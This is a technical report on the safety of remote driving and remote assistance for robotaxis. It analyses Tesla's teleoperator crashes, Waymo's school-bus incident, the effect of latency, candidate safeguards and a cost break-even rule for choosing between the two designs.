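The evidence that divided attention causes mistakes is slightly stronger, and comes from the missed requests in the roadworks simulation. A remote driver usually handles only one car, but may also have to calm a passenger or answer the police. A colleague can take over those conversations so that the driver can concentrate on driving, but this adds another handover.

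### Why delay matters less for advice

Suppose an assistant draws a path around the lorry over a link with a half-second round trip. The car starts half a second later, but the delay doesn't affect how accurately it follows the path, because the ADS steers and brakes using data from the car's own sensors. A working ADS can also reject advice that has gone out of date, as Zoox argued.

For the same reason, the extra latency of Waymo's staff abroad makes little difference to most advice. It adds about 0.2 seconds per round trip, while a beginner takes about half a minute to draw a path. In remote driving, the extra 0.2 seconds would delay every steering correction. Markey's office notes that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

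Delay can still matter if the advice is about something that changes quickly. Advice that a junction is clear may be wrong half a second later, unlike advice that an object is a bag. The ADS then has to notice the change itself, and a later section covers cases where such checks fail.

Designers can bring some of this tolerance to remote driving by letting the operator set the path and the speed separately. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) compares a steering wheel with two systems in which the operator first clicks a path on a map and then sets the car's speed along it. If the link fails, the car can follow the path to a stop, whereas a car steered with the wheel has only the operator's last command.

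Seven people with remote operation experience drove a one-tenth scale car around a 30-metre track with each system. They preferred to enter the path separately, but were significantly faster with the steering wheel. Nobody hit anything, but this is weak evidence about which system is safer, because the top speed corresponded to only 12.6 km/h for a full-size car and the participants had seen the track in advance.

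### What simulators cannot show about rare crashes

Simulators are good for measuring whether delay makes people steer more sharply or feel more strain. Crashes are much harder to study because so few happen. Musicant and colleagues recorded no crashes at 50 ms of delay, three at 150 ms, and three at 150 ms with the predictive display. With 29 drives in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance.

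Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also could not estimate the effect of delay on crashes precisely. The crash rate was 2.29 times as high at the longer delay, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to a sevenfold increase. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the longer delay was safe.

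The study also measured heart rate, in the hope that signs of stress would reveal an overloaded operator before a crash. Those results are doubtful because, in the published table, a longer delay increases both heart rate and the time between heartbeats, which should move in opposite directions.

Simulator crash rates cannot be applied to real roads either. In the study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, the estimated rate with the shorter delay and poorer video was 0.28 crashes per drive, which is far too high for a real service. The researchers packed hazards closely together, and the participants knew that nobody could get hurt. The Las Vegas data have the opposite problem, because the safety driver steps in before anyone can find out whether a mistake would have led to a crash.

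If *n* sessions pass without a crash, one can be 95% confident that the true crash rate is below about 3/*n* per session. After 29 crash-free drives, the rate could still be as high as one in ten. To show that remote driving causes fewer than one crash in 10,000 sessions, a company needs about 30,000 sessions without a crash. At 100 remote drives a day, that takes 300 days, during which the vehicles, software and staff would have to stay much the same.

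## Limits on remote driving, tested against the reported crashes

Of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey, only Tesla lets its remote staff drive, so it is the only one whose crash reports can show how remote driving goes wrong. By October 2026 it had reported five crashes with a remote operator driving. Five crashes are too few for a reliable crash rate, but they can help us check which limits on remote driving would have made a difference.

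### The five crashes

US companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the road safety regulator, NHTSA. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla was the only company that withheld the written account of every crash as confidential business information. In May 2026 it released all 17 accounts it had filed by then, and two of the crashes involved remote driving.

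The first of these crashes happened in Austin in July 2025. A car had stopped on a street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor, an employee supervising the car from on board, requested remote help. The operator took over, gradually sped up and turned towards the left side of the street. The car climbed the kerb and hit a metal fence. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) quotes Tesla's account. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the car was travelling at 8 mph and that the monitor had minor injuries but did not need a hospital stay.

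The second crash was also in Austin, at 3:44 one morning in January 2026. The monitor had asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the regulator's records, lists scrapes to the front-left wing and tyre and no injuries.

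The third crash, in Houston in May 2026, resembles the dead-end street case at the start of this report. A car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. It went onto a grassy slope while remote staff were helping it leave, then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator continued the recovery. The car had no passenger, and Platform Aeronaut again lists no injuries.

*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reported two more crashes in October. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter analysis of NHTSA's data, also counted five in November. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Tesla gave no reason for the takeover in the other, which must be one of the two later crashes.

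This count is easy to get wrong. Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the relevant field of either Austin report, so searching that field finds only three of the five crashes. All five reports list the ADS as "verified engaged", and NHTSA's charts sort crashes by the system engaged just before the crash, so these five look like crashes of an automated system. Some crashes, including the one in January, have more than one version of the report. Anyone counting from the raw data needs to keep only the latest version for each incident and then read the written accounts.

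Press reports are not always a reliable substitute for the crash records. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the safety monitor was behind the wheel in both Austin crashes, but the January record shows only that a monitor was present. A monitor in another seat might not have been able to brake.

The Houston crash is also more ambiguous than the count suggests. For the Austin crashes, Tesla wrote that the operator took control of the vehicle. For Houston, it wrote that the ADS was "being supported remotely" and that the operator "continued to recover the vehicle". Tesla marked the operator as remote, which suggests remote driving. But its operators can also order a slow "nudge", and the speed of 2 mph would fit either. If the operator used a nudge, the collision with the stump points to a risk in scripted moves as much as in remote driving.

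### The missing number of sessions

Lambert's article points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. The database includes only crashes, so this would be true even if Tesla's operators had completed a million other sessions without a crash. An earlier article, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, makes the same observation but acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate, because the company does not disclose how often its operators intervene.

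We can at least calculate what the rate would be for different numbers of sessions. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, a count of five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected count of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7. Dividing those figures by the number of sessions gives the range for the crash rate:

| Remote-driving sessions (assumed) | Sessions a day, July 2025 to September 2026 | Estimated crash rate | 95% range |
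|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 620 to 1 in 86 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 6,200 to 1 in 860 |
| 100,000 | 219 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 62,000 to 1 in 8,600 |

Within each row, chance makes the rate uncertain by a factor of about seven. Because the number of sessions is unknown, the rate also differs by a factor of 100 between the top and bottom rows. Getting the session count from Tesla would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than several more years of crash reports.

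The bottom row looks unlikely. Electrek cites a tracker that counted about 26 active Tesla robotaxis across Austin, Dallas and Houston in mid-2026. With that many cars, 219 sessions a day would average more than eight per car, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's description of remote driving as a last resort for rare cases.

The crash rates of remote driving and the ADS can be compared without knowing the number of sessions. According to Motorhead, Tesla's driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles between 22 January and the end of September 2026 and had 24 crashes. Three of the five remote-driving crashes have happened since 22 January. If all three are among the 24, remote driving accounts for an eighth of the crashes, and it could match the ADS's crash rate per mile only if remote operators had also driven about an eighth of the miles.

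Three crashes is a small number, so chance matters here too. At 95% confidence, the true share of crashes that involve remote driving could be as low as 2.7%. To match the ADS's crash rate per mile, remote driving would then have to account for 2.7% of the 2 million miles, or about 53,000 miles. At Tesla's cap of 10 mph, that would take at least 5,300 hours, or 21 hours of every day in that period. Tesla's operators surely drove much less than this, so remote driving almost certainly causes more crashes per mile than the ADS does.

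That is not very surprising, because operators drive only where the ADS could not continue, often in a tight space, and a mile of such driving is much harder than a mile on an open street. The comparison is a reason not to use remote driving casually, but it does not show that leaving the car where it stopped would have been better.

The reports also omit details a designer would want, including the latency, the video quality, how far the operator had driven, and whether automatic collision avoidance was active. They leave out near misses and any light scrapes that nobody noticed, which are plausible when the driver cannot feel the car.

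Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, as expected, since neither company allows remote driving. This confirms that an advisory design avoids crashes with a remote driver at the controls, but not that it avoids crashes in which bad advice played a part.

### How far the car travels before it stops

A car's stopping distance has two parts: the distance it covers before the brakes come on and the distance it covers while braking. For a speed *v*, a total delay *t* and a deceleration *a*:

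stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Suppose the operator takes one second to react, the network round trip takes 0.3 seconds, and the car brakes at 3 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

| Speed | Before the brakes come on | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.2 m | 0.1 m | 1.3 m |
| 5 mph | 2.9 m | 0.8 m | 3.7 m |
| 9 mph | 5.2 m | 2.7 m | 7.9 m |
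| 10 mph | 5.8 m | 3.3 m | 9.1 m |
| 20 mph | 11.6 m | 13.3 m | 24.9 m |

At low speed, most of the stopping distance comes from the delay before braking. Braking twice as hard would shorten the stop from 10 mph by only 1.7 metres, while cutting the delay from 1.3 seconds to 0.3 would shorten it by 4.5 metres. Neither training nor a better network can take a whole second off a human's response, but a car that brakes by itself can avoid most of the delay.

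In the January crash, the car hit the barricade at about 9 mph, so it had probably hardly slowed down. With a delay of 1.3 seconds, this means the operator either reacted when the barricade was less than about five metres away or did not react at all.

The scraped front-left corner suggests that the operator probably misjudged a gap rather than failed to see the barricade. If the operator thought the car would fit, a shorter stopping distance would not have helped, because the operator had no reason to brake.

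### Which safeguards would have helped

At Tesla's scale, crash counts cannot show whether a safeguard works. Suppose the crash rate is 1 in 2,000 sessions and a new safeguard halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a company would need about 94,000 sessions before the change and another 94,000 after it. At 22 sessions a day, the second batch alone would take almost 12 years. For now, the best available method is to examine each crash and ask what each safeguard would have changed.

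The table does this for the first three crashes. The entries are judgements based on Tesla's short accounts.

| Safeguard | Fence, 8 mph | Barricade, 9 mph | Stump, 2 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover only at standstill | No, the car had already stopped | No, the car had already stopped | No, the car had already stopped |
| Speed cap of 10 mph | No | No | No |
| Speed cap of 2 mph | Perhaps, and a gentler impact | Perhaps, and a gentler impact | No |
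| Link-quality check | Only if the link was poor | Only if the link was poor | Only if the link was poor |
| Automatic stop on link loss | Only if the link failed | Only if the link failed | Only if the link failed |
| Automatic braking | Probably, if it detected the fence | Probably, if it detected the barricade | Doubtful |
| Fixed steering | Perhaps, with the wheels straight | No, the car went straight | Probably not |
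| Distance limit | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Second observer | Doubtful, a monitor was on board | Doubtful, a monitor was on board | Perhaps |

#### Standstill and speed

Requiring the car to stop before the remote operator takes over makes the handover safer, but it doesn't prevent mistakes the operator makes once the car is moving again, and all three of these crashes involved such mistakes.

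The 10 mph cap did not prevent the crashes either, since all three cars were moving more slowly than that. Tesla described both rules in March 2026, after the Austin crashes, and did not say when it had introduced them. It makes little difference whether the rules were already in force, because the remote driving in the Austin crashes would have complied with both.

A speed cap makes crashes less severe. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and at 2 mph it has a 25th of the energy it has at 10 mph. But the fence crash happened at 8 mph and still hurt the safety monitor, so a 10 mph cap does not rule out injuries.

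A 2 mph cap would have given the operators in Austin more time to notice that they were heading for a fence or a barricade. It would also have reduced the stopping distance to 1.3 metres, which is short enough to stop for almost anything the operator can see. But it would not have prevented the Houston crash, because the car was travelling at only 2 mph and nobody had seen the stump it hit.

#### The data link

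Tesla's connection check is sensible, but a connection that is good when the session starts can get worse ten seconds later, so the check has to continue for as long as the operator is driving. It should measure the worst recent delays as well as the average.

Tesla's letter to Markey does not describe what the car does if the link fails while an operator is driving. Braking is the obvious response, but the designer has to decide how long the car should wait first. If it waits half a second and then brakes at 3 m/s², it travels another 5.6 metres from 10 mph, or 0.6 metres from 2 mph. A shorter wait reduces this distance but makes the car stop for shorter dropouts, perhaps halfway across a junction.

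Nothing in Tesla's accounts of the first three crashes points to a poor link, but this is weak evidence because the company may not have mentioned one. Better connections might not have prevented these crashes, since a remote driver could misjudge a gap or hit a hidden stump even over a perfect link.

#### Automatic braking

Amit Rosenzweig, the chief executive of Ottopia, which sells remote operation systems, argued in 2021 that nobody should drive a car remotely without automatic protection against collisions. Some early systems switched off the car's automated functions when a remote driver took over. Rosenzweig wanted to keep these functions running so that the car would warn the operator about obstacles and brake if necessary, whatever the operator was doing.

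His company sells such a system, but the physics supports his argument. He estimates that a car at 30 mph travels at least 35 feet before a remote driver brakes, compared with about 30 feet with a driver on board. His estimate allows only 0.1 seconds for the connection, less than any round trip disclosed to Markey. With a 0.3-second delay, the distance is 44 feet.

The car's own braking does not depend on the network. If its software needs 0.2 seconds to respond to an obstacle, the car can stop from 9 mph in about 3.5 metres, less than half the 7.9 metres that a remote driver needs. The car can also brake when the operator is looking at the wrong screen. Of the safeguards in the table, automatic braking would have been the most likely to prevent both Austin crashes.

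Tesla's letter lists several conditions for remote driving, including limits on speed and acceleration, but not automatic braking. The cars may still have had automatic braking, but if so, it failed to prevent at least two collisions.

Such failures are plausible, because cars sometimes miss obstacles when they manoeuvre by themselves. Electrek describes two Tesla robotaxis that drove into metal chains across parking lot entrances, one at 6 mph in September 2025 and the other at 5 mph in May 2026. Neither crash involved a remote driver. A low stump hidden on a grassy slope might be at least as hard to detect as a chain.

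Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets Tesla owners call a parked car to them, provides similar evidence. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists 97 crashes and no injuries. The investigators attributed the problem to limits in what the system could observe around the car and to its response to blocked cameras and parking gates. These records do not show how well automatic braking would work under a remote driver, but a buyer should test it on chains, gates, barricades and low objects before relying on it.

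Automatic braking can also stop the car for a false obstacle, the problem that came up in the Munich comparison. One compromise is to allow an override only at 2 mph and only for the object the operator has identified on camera, so the rest of the protection stays active.

#### Steering and distance

Waymo's tool for moving a car onto the shoulder holds the steering at a fixed angle. This prevents the overcorrection that delay causes and makes the car's path predictable before it moves. A fixed angle might have prevented the fence crash, where the operator turned left, although the wrong angle would also have taken the car to the kerb. It would not have prevented the January crash, because the car was already going straight.

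A distance limit makes the car stop after a few metres and wait for another command, which also limits its speed without a separate cap. If a car accelerates at 1 m/s², brakes at 3 m/s² and may travel only three metres at a time, it never exceeds about 4.7 mph. Under that rule, the operator in the fence crash could not have reached 8 mph and would have had at least one more chance to look at the kerb.

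Pauses could also have helped in Houston. The car left the road before it hit the stump. A forced stop between the two would have given the operator a chance to ask whether to continue over grass or send someone, though the operator might still have decided to go on.

Limiting the distance of each move slows the drive. Covering 200 metres would take 67 moves. If the operator looks around for three seconds between moves, the drive would take over six minutes, compared with less than one at a steady 10 mph. Distance limits therefore suit getting a car around a lorry, but not out of a long stretch of roadworks.

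Two of the three crashes happened after the car had left the road surface, which suggests also requiring operators to keep the wheels on the pavement. This would have prevented the fence crash and probably the stump crash, but it would also have ruled out the rescue in the dead-end street. An operator could reasonably cross a paved verge that is clearly visible on camera, but should leave long grass to someone who can walk over it first.

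#### A second observer

A second person in the control centre could watch the side and rear cameras while the operator looks ahead. The Austin crashes give reason to doubt that this would help, because both cars crashed with a safety monitor on board who could see the street directly, a better view than an observer at a screen would have. The monitors may have had no quick way to stop the car, or they may have trusted the operator.

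An observer is also slow to prevent a crash once the car is moving, because they have to notice the hazard and speak up, and then the operator has to react. If this adds one second, the car travels another four metres at 9 mph. With a stop button, the observer wouldn't have to go through the operator, but the network delay would remain.

Observers are probably more useful before the car moves. Two people can compare what they see, agree on a path and discuss whether a gap is wide enough. In Houston, a second person might have objected to driving on the grass. This check takes perhaps half a minute and does not need two people for the whole session, which matters when other cars are waiting for help.

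### What a low speed cap gives up

The 2 mph cap makes the stopping distance very short, but it also slows the recovery. A 200-metre drive takes three minutes and 44 seconds at 2 mph, compared with 45 seconds at 10 mph. During those three extra minutes, the operator is unavailable to other cars and the traffic behind has to wait.

Crossing other traffic is a bigger problem. Suppose a stuck car has to move 12 metres to clear a two-lane road, starting from a standstill and accelerating at 1 m/s². With a 10 mph cap it needs about five seconds, in which a car approaching at 30 mph covers 65 metres. With a 2 mph cap it needs about 14 seconds, and the approaching car covers 185 metres. The operator may not be able to see that far on compressed video, and on a busy road a gap that long may never come.

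The slower car is therefore safer beside a parked lorry but more dangerous in the middle of a junction. On a freeway, neither speed cap lets the car rejoin traffic. A remote driver there can do little more than move it onto the shoulder. A scripted move like Waymo's can also do that if the shoulder is next to the car.

A speed cap that varies with how much clear road the operator can see would avoid some of these losses. The stopping-distance table can be used in reverse to set the cap at about 5 mph when the operator can see only four metres of it and 10 mph when they can see ten. The software could enforce this by measuring the free space ahead. The cap would then depend on the same sensors as automatic braking, so a fixed upper limit would still be useful.

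If a remote driver can't move a stuck vehicle, someone must recover it on site, which is becoming harder for some vehicles. On 3 September 2026 Tesla started commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A firefighter or field technician can't get in and drive such a car away. They need a portable controller, a remote operator or a tow truck, so a strict limit on remote driving hinders recovery more for this vehicle than for one with ordinary controls.

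## How wrong advice causes errors when nobody can drive remotely

An advisory design rules out crashes like Tesla's, but remote staff can still give wrong answers. In January 2026, a remote assistant in Michigan gave a one-word answer to a Waymo car in Texas, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

### The Austin school bus

The main source is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate.

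At about 7:55 am on 12 January, in clear weather, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin. The street has two through lanes each way, no central divider and a 35 mph limit. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped.

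An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The stopped Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed.

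The Waymo at first behaved better than the four cars that had already gone past. Its ADS stopped correctly, then drove on after a human gave it wrong information, so human error entered even though the human was only advising.

The car might eventually have driven on without an answer, because Waymo's cars had passed school buses by themselves before. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that an August 2025 software release caused some cars to be classified as in the bus's way and needing to move. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The January error came after that update and involved a remote assistant.

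Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor outdated images from a slow connection is likely to explain the assistant's wrong advice, though Markey's office asks about both. The Waymo assistants without US licences work abroad, and this assistant was in Michigan. The bus was apparently showing its signals when the Waymo stopped, and its stop arms were still out when the car left, so even an image several seconds old should have shown them.

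NTSB has not explained the assistant's answer, so the possible reasons given here are guesses. The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, and a "No" to either part releases the car. The assistant may also have seen four cars drive past and assumed that the bus was not loading, or looked at a frame in which the flashing lights were dark.

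NTSB has since added another Austin school bus incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The board has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November because most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the software fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) lists 19 violations recorded by Austin's school district and six by Atlanta's. Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That period includes the summer holidays,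 and a citation requires someone to record the violation, which is easier in Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras.

It is unclear how many of the 25 violations involved a remote assistant. In December 2025, before the January incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for video of any remote assistance in each case, and for the criteria the ADS or an assistant uses to decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus.

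### Why the car had little reason to reject the answer

When an assistant draws a path through a parked lorry, the ADS can check the path against its own sensor data and refuse it. But the ADS asks a factual question because its own data didn't settle the matter, so it may have no way to tell that the answer is wrong.

How much it has depends on how unsure it was. Let *p* be the software's estimate, before the answer, of the chance that the bus's signals are active, and let *e* be the chance that an assistant answers wrongly. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active anyway is:

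*p* × *e* / (*p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*))

If assistants are wrong once in a hundred answers (an assumed rate), this gives:

| Software's estimate before the answer | Chance that the signals are active despite a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

In the bottom two rows, there is good reason for the car to stay where it is. But an ADS that estimates a 99% probability of active signals has little need to request advice. Most cases in which the ADS could overrule a wrong answer are therefore ones in which it would not have sent the question.

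The middle of the range matters most for design. If the software estimates a 90% chance that a bus is active and the car drives on after a "No", it will be passing an active bus about one time in twelve. If the designers accept a risk of one in a thousand, a single "No" is enough only when the software's own estimate was below about 9%. The software therefore has to combine its estimate with the answer. If it replaces the estimate with the answer, the car will act on the assistant's error. In its account, NTSB gives no figure for the Waymo's estimate and doesn't explain how the software used the reply.

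### Which errors the vehicle can catch

| Kind of error | Example | What the vehicle can catch | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The assistant calls a red light green | An answer that conflicts with strong evidence from the car's sensors | A wrong answer about something the sensors could not settle |
| Permission | The assistant approves a move after a crash, with someone under the car | People and objects that the sensors detect | Hazards out of the sensors' view, and breaches of traffic rules the software has been told to set aside |
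| Path | The assistant draws a path over fresh concrete | Solid obstacles and gaps that are too narrow | Surfaces that look drivable and are not |
| Timing | The assistant reports a clear junction, and a cyclist arrives before the car moves | Anything that has moved into the path | A changed signal that the car could not read in the first place |

The vehicle can catch path errors most easily, because its sensors measure the space the path would cross. Factual errors are the hardest to catch, particularly when the remote assistant tells the ADS to ignore something, which fits the Munich experts' ranking.

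Letting a car move after a crash requires special care, because the move could kill someone trapped underneath, where cameras and lidar may not detect them. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old girl, who walked to the kerb with minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that an assistant in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. Nothing in the account suggests that this advice was wrong.

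Designers can reduce timing errors by making each answer expire. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, according to its letter to Markey. If an assistant correctly answers that a bus's lights are off and the bus driver switches them on a second later, the car should discard the old answer, but it can do so only if it detects the change.

### Koopman's argument

Koopman argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that responsibility for safety depends on whether the remote person's decision can harm someone on the road. He rejects the usual industry inference that, because a remote human without a steering wheel is not driving, the computer remains responsible for safety.

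He reaches this conclusion by listing decisions an assistant may have to make, including how to interpret a traffic signal or a police officer's gesture, when to go at a crowded four-way stop, and whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light. Human drivers make the same decisions, and a court could blame them for any of these. The decisions are no less dangerous when someone at a desk makes them.

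In January 2024, two years before the Austin case, a Waymo entered a junction against a red light after a remote assistant gave it a wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. Nobody reported an injury. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) uses this case to ask what the assistant was doing, if not driving. He proposes that anyone whose input can directly cause an accident is in some sense a driver, and that for current systems this should probably include everyone who gives remote assistance involving vehicle motion.

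This definition is so broad that a firefighter who waves a robotaxi into a hole would count as its driver. It also conflicts with SAE International's standard, under which the ADS in both Waymo cases was still performing the whole dynamic driving task. But the safety argument does not depend on calling the person a driver. Someone can affect whether a car hits a moped without steering it, so a company that calls this person an adviser still needs to know how often they are wrong.

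Koopman would hold the manufacturer, not the assistants, responsible whenever its computer accepts bad advice. If the computer cannot handle a situation, he thinks it should hand the driving to a qualified human. He expects remote driving to be impractical in most places, and there the human would have to be a safety driver in the car.

### The companies' reply

The companies say in their letters to Markey that the ADS still avoids collisions while it follows advice, that it can reject the advice, and that advice is far less sensitive to delay than remote driving.

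The last point is sound, since no assistant can oversteer into a fence.

The argument that a car can refuse bad advice is sound for suggested paths, and Waymo writes that it tests this in every software release cycle. But the Austin assistant answered a factual question instead of suggesting a path. To show that refusal also works for facts, a company would have to give its software wrong answers in tests and count how often the car acts on them.

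Collision avoidance does protect people, and it is probably the main reason so few known advice errors have hurt anyone. The Waymo in Austin would very likely have stayed put if a child had been standing in front of it. In the recall report, Waymo likewise stresses that all the sensors on its cars kept working while the cars passed the buses.

But the protection is limited by the car's stopping distance, as the Santa Monica crash shows. The car was travelling at 17 mph when the girl came out from between two vehicles, and it braked but still hit her. At that speed, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs nearly six metres to stop. The law makes drivers wait for a school bus because children may step out from behind it closer than that, so a car needs to obey this rule even if it can avoid the people it sees.

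Koopman also doubts that sensor data always overrides a mistaken belief. He points to a Cruise robotaxi that hit a city bus, apparently because its camera-based software overrode what the lidar had detected.

Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Only Motional reported none, and Markey's office notes that Motional typically has a human supervisor in the car. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential. Zoox referred to its public crash reports, which would not include a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anything. Waymo's letter is dated 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident and two weeks before the NTSB published its account.

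The lack of data matters because assistants answer questions far more often than remote drivers drive cars. Suppose a fleet sends 3,000 requests an hour, 1% of them are safety-critical questions, and assistants get one in a thousand of those wrong. Assistants would then give a wrong answer to a safety-critical question about every 33 hours. Most of these errors would do no harm, because many would keep the car waiting and others would release it onto an empty road. But once released, the car drives at the ADS's normal speed, whereas Tesla's remote drivers may not exceed 10 mph.

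### Safeguards and the waiting they cost

The screen could ask a more neutral question, such as what the bus's lights and stop arms are doing, instead of whether the bus has active signals. The choices could be "flashing or out", "off and folded" and "can't tell". This removes the double question and does not hint at the expected answer. The "can't tell" button is the most valuable part, since an unsure assistant who has only "Yes" and "No" must guess. Reading the choices might add a few seconds, and each "can't tell" answer adds the time needed to look again or ask another person.

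A remote assistant who sees that the car detected a flashing red light four seconds ago is less likely to overlook it. A ten-second replay would also show flashes that a single frame misses, but it would take ten seconds to watch. With either kind of evidence, the assistant may simply agree with the software, which defeats the purpose of asking. The designer can avoid this by collecting the assistant's answer first and showing the evidence only if it conflicts with that answer. Most requests then take no longer than before.

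A second person needs to confirm only the answers that release the car, because a wrong "Yes" in Austin would have just kept the car stopped, as the law already required. Based on the times Nick, Käppler and Deml measured, asking the second person after the first has answered would add about half a minute, plus any time in the queue. Asking both at once avoids most of that delay but occupies two people for every question, which lengthens the queue for everyone else in a surge.

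The benefit of asking a second person depends on whether the two people make mistakes independently. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong once in 10,000 answers. If half of the errors come from a picture that would mislead anybody, both are wrong about once in 200, which only halves the original error rate. The second person should therefore see a different camera view or a replay, but not the first answer.

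The car could wait by default, staying put unless both the answer and the car's own evidence indicate that it may go. If a school bus takes a minute to load, the car loses at most a minute, and the problem ends when the bus folds its stop arms. A dark traffic light may stay dark for hours, and in the San Francisco blackout this kind of waiting stalled many of Waymo's cars. Waiting by default suits situations that soon end by themselves. In other situations, the car also needs a time limit, after which it takes another route or staff treat it as stuck.

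Koopman mentions a more cautious option, in which robotaxis would use the bus positions in online tracking apps to stay away from school buses. They would then take detours instead of waiting. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils, and Waymo refused.

After a human's answer releases a car, its speed could be limited to 5 mph while it passes the hazard. With automatic braking, it could then stop in less than a metre. Covering 30 metres takes about 13 seconds at 5 mph and three at 20 mph, so the limit adds about ten seconds. This would suit a stopped bus but not a red light, where a slow car spends longer in the path of cross traffic.

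Waymo already certifies its assistants by task and requires recertification training every six months. If its system worked as described, the assistant in Austin was certified for that question, so certification alone did not prevent the error. Certifying by task also splits the staff into smaller groups, which makes waits longer and more common. Suppose 14 people share enough 30-second requests to keep ten of them busy. About 17% of requests have to wait, and those wait 7.5 seconds on average. If the company divides both staff and requests into two equal groups, 32% have to wait, and those wait 15 seconds on average.

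How a company treats mistakes and speed also affects the answers its assistants give. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and immediately withdraws their certification after a mistake. Aurora investigates how an error arose and may change its tools or procedures, which could catch a badly worded question that retraining one assistant would miss. A company could also stop timing assistants on questions where a wrong answer can let the car drive into danger. Koopman thinks a person who has to take over in a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it, while Waymo's assistants usually reply within a few seconds.

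## Weighing the two designs for a given fleet and road

A remote driver may hit a barricade, and a car that accepts only advice may block an ambulance. To choose between these risks, a buyer has to measure them on the same scale. Money is the usual choice, although some kinds of harm are hard to price. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the stops that remote driving can end and advice cannot.
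2. Estimate the harm that a stopped car does per minute where those stops happen.
3. Estimate how many minutes remote driving saves compared with sending a field crew.
4. Compare the harm avoided with the expected cost of crashes during remote driving.

### Counting the stops

Remote driving has no advantage over remote advice at most stops, because the car drives on by itself, an assistant's answer gets it moving, or no remote operator could move it. Patchy mobile coverage rules out remote driving at more stops, since it can split the area where remote driving works into separate patches, which Hans and Walter call islands.

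The best evidence is the fleet's own record of field recoveries. For each one, a reviewer can use the video and link data to judge whether a remote driver could have moved the car.

This section uses an invented fleet with 1,000 stops a month that need human help. Remote advice resolves 900 of them. Of the other 100, 30 could be resolved by a short scripted move, 40 only by remote driving, and 30 need a field crew under any design.

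### The break-even rule

Suppose a stopped car does *h* dollars of harm per minute, and remote driving gets it moving *m* minutes sooner than a field crew would. Each remote-driving session has a probability *p* of ending in a crash, and a crash costs *C* dollars on average. Each session then avoids *h* × *m* dollars of harm and adds *p* × *C* dollars of expected crash cost. Remote driving lowers the total when *p* × *C* is less than *h* × *m*, which means:

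*p* < *h* × *m* / *C*

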